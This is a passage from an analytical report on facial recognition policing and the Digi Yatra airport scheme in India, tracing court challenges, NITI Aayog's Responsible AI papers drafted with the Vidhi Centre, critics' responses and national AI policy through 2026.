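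Tripathi and Jain, in *Explained*, reported from RTI replies that Delhi Police treats a similarity score above 80 per cent as a positive match. The police call anything lower a false positive but may still pursue it with corroborating evidence. The Wire noted that in a 2018 test, Amazon's software, at its default setting of 80 per cent, wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to photographs of people who had been arrested. But companies calculate their scores differently, so the same threshold may be strict in one system and loose in another. Judging how strict Delhi's threshold is would require its own error rates, which the police did not disclose in reply to several RTI requests from The Wire.

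These cases also matter for Vipra's map. The inspector came from the Crime Branch, a specialised unit, and the searches followed a riot. If much of Delhi's use of FRT works like this, the number of local stations per resident will be a poor predictor of who gets searched. Muslims could still bear more of the errors, but showing this would require records of the searches.

### Where Delhi uses it now

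In February 2025, Delhi Police told The Wire that a contract with Bharat Electronics, a state-owned company, had put 6,630 cameras in the areas of 50 police stations, with FRT available in 10 per cent of them, or about 660. If the police released the locations of the FRT cameras, a researcher could compare the Muslim share of areas with and without FRT. That would test Vipra's hypothesis far better than using station boundaries did.

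A separate and larger programme, the Safe City project, began with a pilot in the North and North West districts. Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project* reports that police in the North West district have arrested at least 200 suspects since April 2024. The home minister opened the latest phase in February 2026. The News Minute's *Explained* reports that 2,100 AI-enabled cameras were working then, that the police planned to add 10,000 in the first phase, and that the whole network has about 25,000 cameras. Reports differ widely on the size of the gallery, putting it at over 20,000 known criminals, about 300,000 records or about 350,000.

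The legal basis has changed only slightly since Jauhar wrote. The Home Ministry says that the system operates under a Delhi Police order of 9 June 2022, which allows FRT to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals". The police issued that order themselves, and it is not a statute. Parliament also passed the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act in 2022, which lets police take photographs and other measurements of people they have arrested, among others. The Act may help to justify a gallery of arrested people's photographs, but it gives police no express power to scan a crowd.

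### The challenges in court

The first major court challenge came from Telangana, where the police had not replied to Jauhar and Vipra. During a Covid lockdown in Hyderabad, officers stopped S. Q. Masood, a social activist, and asked him to take off his mask. When he refused, they photographed him with it on. Masood petitioned the High Court, arguing that the state's use of FRT was unnecessary and disproportionate and lacked safeguards. In January 2022 the court asked the state government to respond, as JURIST's *India court directs government to reply to policing and facial recognition technology* (2022) reported. The Hyderabad police credited FRT with deterring crime and helping to catch criminals, according to Context's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court*.

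Jha (2023), in *Hyderabad Police justify facial recognition surveillance, top cop denies using it*, reported that Hyderabad's police commissioner had told the court the system was entirely legal, and that the police denied using it covertly or without consent. The denial is hard to reconcile with Masood's account of refusing. The court does not appear to have ruled, so the case has not yet settled whether police need a statute.

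The Supreme Court may now reach that question first. In June 2026 the Cockroach Janta Party and student groups began a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site. A. A. Rahim, an opposition member of Parliament, petitioned the court in July, alleging in *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (2026) that police had scanned protesters' faces with a surveillance vehicle and smart glasses, without notice and without any law that allowed it. The respondents include the two companies that supplied the equipment. Rahim's lawyer told the judges that private companies held the data, The Pioneer reported in *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026). Jauhar and Vipra had warned of much the same thing in 2021.

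Delhi Police answered in August that it had looked only for people with criminal records and did not build profiles of everyone present. Roy reported in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* that the police counted 2,873 such people at the site between 20 and 26 July, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each. The police also said that the system holds details of people accused of serious offences, so a "criminal record" here need not mean a conviction. To find people with records, the software has to compare every face it captures with the gallery, so it searches everyone even if it then deletes the data of those who don't match.

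Some of the 2,873 matches may be false. Rahim puts the crowd at more than 10,000 at its peak. Comparing 10,000 faces with a gallery of 350,000 takes 3.5 billion comparisons. Even at a hypothetical rate of one false match per 10 million comparisons, the software would produce 350 false matches. The police figure therefore means little without the number of faces scanned and the number of matches officers confirmed by other means.

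A separate petition in the Delhi High Court objects to the constant filming of protesters. The Solicitor General, representing the police, called it "luxury litigation" and pointed out that protesters film one another. *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?* (Jain, 2026) reports that on 3 November the Supreme Court issued notice on a plea against facial surveillance at protest sites, and that Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked what privacy a person can reasonably expect in public. If people can expect none, the police would not have to pass the Puttaswamy test. But Justice Chandrachud wrote in his 2017 opinion that people do not lose their privacy merely by being in a public place, though he accepted that they can expect less of it there than at home.

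## Advice to government on responsible AI, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, ALTR was helping NITI Aayog write general principles for AI while also criticising police use of facial recognition. NITI Aayog published the principles in February and a paper on putting them into practice in August. Vidhi says that ALTR contributed extensive research. Anna Roy, the NITI Aayog official in charge of the series, confirmed that Vidhi had worked with her team on AI ethics. Neither Vidhi nor Roy specified which parts of the work came from Vidhi.

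The seven Responsible AI principles are:

1. Safety and reliability: a system works as intended and has safeguards for the people it affects.
2. Equality: it treats similar people in similar circumstances equally.
3. Inclusivity and non-discrimination: it does not shut people out or disadvantage them because of, say, religion, caste or sex.
4. Privacy and security: only authorised people use personal data, and only for specified and necessary purposes.
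5. Transparency: outsiders can examine and audit it.
6. Accountability: the public can find out who answers for any harm.
7. Protection and reinforcement of positive human values: nobody uses it to profile people or to violate their fundamental rights.

The principles are non-binding advice. NITI Aayog chose facial recognition as the first test of the principles and commissioned ALTR to apply them to Digi Yatra, which lets air passengers in India pass airport checkpoints by facial recognition.

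### From draft to research paper

NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2022), a draft for public comment, named Vidhi as "Knowledge Partner" and credited Jauhar, Vipra, Dhruv Somayajula and Trishee Goyal. Two NITI Aayog employees helped write it, and several ministries gave input, including the Home Ministry, which controls Delhi Police. NITI Aayog followed it with a white paper in June, *Responsible AI for All* (2023), and a research paper in April, *Responsible AI for All* (2024). Both later versions carry NITI Aayog's notice that the findings are Vidhi's alone, so the recommendations are not government policy, even though they appear in a government series.

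| Subject | Draft, November 2022 | Research paper, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Must bind state agencies, including the police, and protect biometric data | One line noting that the IT ministry is working on a framework |
| Constitutional test for new systems | Puttaswamy test, with all four stages of proportionality | Puttaswamy test, with the four stages only in an earlier table |
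| Publishing standards on explainability, bias and errors for Digi Yatra | An agency "must" take responsibility | An agency "may" take responsibility, though a body "must" still create standards against bias |
| Liability for harm | No request for rules in the advice on legislation | Rules should settle who is liable and to what extent |
| Private companies | Advice aimed at public systems | Most advice covers private systems too |
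| Surveillance in India | Several Indian cities rank among the world's most surveilled | Sentence removed |

The biggest cut, already made in the white paper, removed the demand that a data protection law restrain the police. The IT ministry had published a new data protection bill in November 2022, while the consultation was open, so advice about the previous bill was out of date. But the new bill also let the government exempt its own agencies, so the demand still applied. The later versions don't explain the cut.

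The replacement line was accurate in June 2023. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act two months later, but the 2024 text still refers to "a prospective data protection law". It also lists Digi Yatra at only three airports, though the scheme had reached 13 by the end of 2023. NITI Aayog seems to have reissued the white paper with little updating.

### Testing Digi Yatra

To enrol in Digi Yatra, a passenger proves her identity through an app, which stores a digital credential on her phone. She shares the credential with the airport before a flight, and checkpoint cameras compare her face with it. Anyone who doesn't enrol can show documents to security staff instead.

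Vidhi compared the scheme's policy document with the seven principles. It did not test the software or measure queues, and NITI Aayog acknowledges in the final text that nobody had yet studied the effect on service in depth. NITI Aayog also had an interest in the outcome, because in 2021 it had run a competition to find a start-up that could build the system for the Digi Yatra Foundation, the not-for-profit company that runs the scheme.

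The policy promises to delete face data from the airport's database 24 hours after departure, but its privacy guidelines let operators change the deletion settings "based on security requirements". If 30,000 passengers a day used the scheme at a large airport, a database cleared after a day would hold about 30,000 faces. If a security agency had the period extended to 30 days, passengers might never find out, and the database would hold up to 900,000 faces, more than twice the highest figure reported for Delhi Police's gallery.

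Vidhi recommended that the scheme's operating procedures set a retention period for each type of data and list every security exception. An ethics committee would define the exceptions and review them regularly, and any sharing of data with security agencies would have to pass the Puttaswamy test. Listing the exceptions would make them visible, but the organisation deploying the technology would probably appoint the committee. Operating procedures are not a law, so a long extension of the retention period could still fail the first part of the test, which requires one.

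The policy also let a "head of the family" consent for adult relatives. A man booking flights for his wife and mother, for example, could consent for both. Vidhi considered this a breach of the equality principle, because the women are as capable of deciding as he is, and recommended that Digi Yatra obtain explicit consent from each adult. Vidhi did not discuss who should consent for children.

Digi Yatra passengers can also agree to share their data with cab operators and other businesses. A pre-ticked consent box would share the data of everyone who ignored it, so Vidhi recommended an opt-in that passengers could withdraw at any time. The policy already provided for opt-in, and Vidhi was asking Digi Yatra to keep it. Vidhi also recommended contracts requiring the businesses to protect the data.

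It is hard to identify anything Digi Yatra changed because of this advice. Voluntary enrolment and 24-hour deletion were already in the policy when Vidhi examined it. In early 2024 passengers complained that airport staff had enrolled them at terminal entrances without asking, and the civil aviation ministry replied that the scheme was voluntary. Digi Yatra does not appear to have published a list of security exceptions.

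### Advice for other uses of facial recognition

Vidhi also recommended that every government facial recognition system be required to pass the Puttaswamy test. It proposed further rules on bias, transparency and liability for facial recognition in general, but left open whether these should be a statute, official codes of practice or self-regulation by industry. A person wrongly matched could sue under a statute but might have no remedy under a voluntary code.

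Organisations that deploy the technology would set up ethics committees to decide on acceptable error rates, oversee its use and publish annual reports. Developers would have their own committees and undergo regular external audits of their algorithms and training data. The software would give no result when its confidence fell below a set level, and a person would take over doubtful cases. People harmed by a system could complain to an ombudsman and, in some cases, receive compensation.

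Before buying a system, an agency would assess the risks and describe the problem it wanted to solve, so that suppliers could propose something other than facial recognition. The contract would state the supplier's responsibility for errors and bias, and these terms would be public. Jauhar and Vipra had failed to get any such contract from the police.

Agencies would also publish error rates, overall and by group. NITI Aayog's final text cites an audit of four commercial systems on Indian electoral rolls, which found average error rates of 0.5 per cent for men and 3 per cent for women. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, the overall rate would be 1.75 per cent, which does not show that the rate for women is six times the rate for men.

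The duty to be open has a large exception. Agencies could withhold information about urgent surveillance meant to counter a critical security threat or defuse a "law-and-order situation". Police could describe many protests as law-and-order situations, including the sit-in at Jantar Mantar in 2026.

### What the critics wanted

In *Read our response to the Niti Aayog's draft discussion paper*, Anushka Jain, writing for the Internet Freedom Foundation, called for a complete ban on police use of facial recognition. The foundation had counted at least 29 police projects in India. Jain argued that facial recognition will always make some errors, that nobody can predict when, and that these errors can do irreversible harm in policing. Jain accepted that people misidentify suspects too, so the case for a ban rests mainly on how police act on a match. The final discussion paper contains no ban and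 drops the draft's demand for a law that binds the police, which Jain had noted but considered insufficient.

Jain also doubted the value of software that explains its matches, because an innocent person under arrest gains little from learning whether the software focused on the nose or the ears. The later versions add that independent audits and ethics committees should back up such explanations. The main text contains no response to Jain's call for a ban on emotion recognition, which is said to read feelings from faces.

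Jain also objected that the paper relied on version 7.5 of the Digi Yatra policy, which was not publicly available. The latest version Jain could find was 5.2, from 2018. The final text still cites version 7.5 and praises Digi Yatra for disclosing how it works.

Jain's estimate of delays is less convincing because it assumes every traveller uses Digi Yatra. Bengaluru airport handled 94,330 travellers on one day in October 2022, so a 2 per cent error rate would mean about 1,886 failed checks. If a third of travellers used Digi Yatra, about 630 checks would fail, and those travellers could still show their documents.

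A study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU) proposed two moratoriums in *Recommendations and Suggestions on the NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* (Singh, Kansra and colleagues, 2022). The first would halt all facial recognition until Parliament authorised each use by statute, and the second would halt police use until the software was 100 per cent accurate. If Jain is right that errors will never disappear, the second would be a permanent ban on police use. The final text adopted neither.

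The JNU group also asked for procedural safeguards as a fourth part of the Puttaswamy test, but the final recommendation kept only three parts. The group wanted national quality standards. The final text calls for a body to create and maintain standards against bias for Digi Yatra, but it leaves standards for other systems to the ethics committees of the organisations that deploy them. The group also asked whom auditors would serve, what standard they would apply and who would pay. The final text still calls audits a "light touch" form of self-regulation and does not settle who pays. The new line on liability partly meets the group's demand for penalties and compensation, though nothing shows that its comments prompted the change.

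Singh and colleagues cited Vipra's Delhi study as evidence that the police algorithm could discriminate, in effect using one Vidhi paper against another. But Vipra mapped police stations and did not test an algorithm.

The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body, broadly supported the draft. It wanted separate rules for one-to-one and one-to-many matching, attention to children, and regulatory sandboxes, where developers test systems under a regulator's supervision. The final text explains why one-to-many matching is riskier but applies largely the same rules to both. Its main chapters don't discuss risks specific to children or propose sandboxes.

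### Why the advice was softer than the police studies

Vipra had called for a halt in Delhi, and the police studies had rejected more inclusive datasets as the answer to bias because better data would not change whom the police search. For NITI Aayog, by contrast, Vidhi set conditions for using the technology and recommended more representative data.

One line in a table of risks is harder to reconcile. It describes access to "a pan-India database of facial information and biometrics" as essential to a robust system, but a few pages later there is a warning against reusing people's face images without their consent. The line was already in the 2022 draft, so it did not come from the consultation. Developers could get varied data without a national database. Two hundred paid volunteers from each of 500 communities would provide 100,000 faces, in a country of more than 1.4 billion people. The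 line may have been meant only to call for data covering every region, but this is not stated.

The different use partly explains the contrast. Digi Yatra passengers choose to enrol and can show a document if the cameras fail to recognise them, while people scanned by the police have neither option. But the general recommendations also cover the police, and there too Vidhi asked for conditions rather than a halt. According to the introduction, facial recognition should always be voluntary and require consent. Taken literally, that would rule out scanning a crowd for suspects, but the recommendations don't include such a ban.

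NITI Aayog's purpose in commissioning the work probably mattered more. It wanted a guide to responsible use in a scheme already under way, which left little room to ask whether the state should use the technology at all. Payment may also have had an influence, but the evidence is mixed, since the 2022 draft was also commissioned work and called for legal limits on the police.

Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Right to Privacy in the Digital Age* (2022) came out six months before the draft and has the same four Vidhi authors. They wrote it in response to an open call from the UN human rights office. They described police use of facial recognition as arbitrary and unregulated, and argued that surveillance may need its own law even after India passed a data protection law. Their views are unlikely to have changed much in six months, but the UN had asked about threats to privacy, while NITI Aayog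 had asked how to use the technology responsibly.

A weakness of the Digi Yatra advice is its heavy reliance on consent. The earlier UN submission, by the same authors, argued that consent is often a poor safeguard because people face take-it-or-leave-it terms, tire of reading notices and encounter designs that steer their choices. The JNU group made a similar objection and proposed that whoever obtains consent should also have a duty to ensure that no harm results.

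### Children's data and exemptions for the state

Much of the UN submission concerned the data protection bill of 2019, which required a parent's consent to process the data of anyone under 18. Vidhi thought that age was too high. It argued that teenagers would lie about their age and that services would then fail to give them suitable protection. Girls could lose more access than boys, because many Indian parents restrict daughters' internet use more tightly. Children in abusive homes might have to ask an abuser for permission to seek help online. Checking ages would also mean collecting more data from parents. Vidhi preferred a duty on companies to design services around children's rights and their growing ability to decide for themselves.

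Vidhi also objected to the bill's exemptions for government agencies. The Aadhaar authority and the income tax department had asked for exemptions before the bill was final. Vidhi questioned why an exempt agency should be excused from basic duties such as reporting data breaches.

Parliament did not follow this advice in the 2023 Act. It kept broad exemptions for the state. It also kept 18 as the age at which people can consent to the use of their data, although the government may lower that age for services that handle children's data safely.

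### National policy in 2025 and 2026

The IT ministry published India's AI governance guidelines in November 2025. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras drafted them, and no Vidhi researcher was a member. The guidelines recommend relying on existing laws and voluntary measures for now instead of passing a general AI law. They also propose a governance group drawn from across government, an expert committee to advise it and a national database of AI incidents.

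The guidelines also have seven principles, and several resemble those of 2021, including fairness, accountability and safety. The committee took them from a 2025 report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, so the resemblance doesn't show that it followed NITI Aayog or Vidhi. Privacy is no longer a separate principle, and a new principle favours "innovation over restraint".

In February 2026 the government amended its rules for online platforms to require labels on AI-generated images, audio and video, and to shorten the deadline for removing unlawful content. Neither the guidelines nor the amendment requires police forces or airports to publish the error rates of their facial recognition systems.
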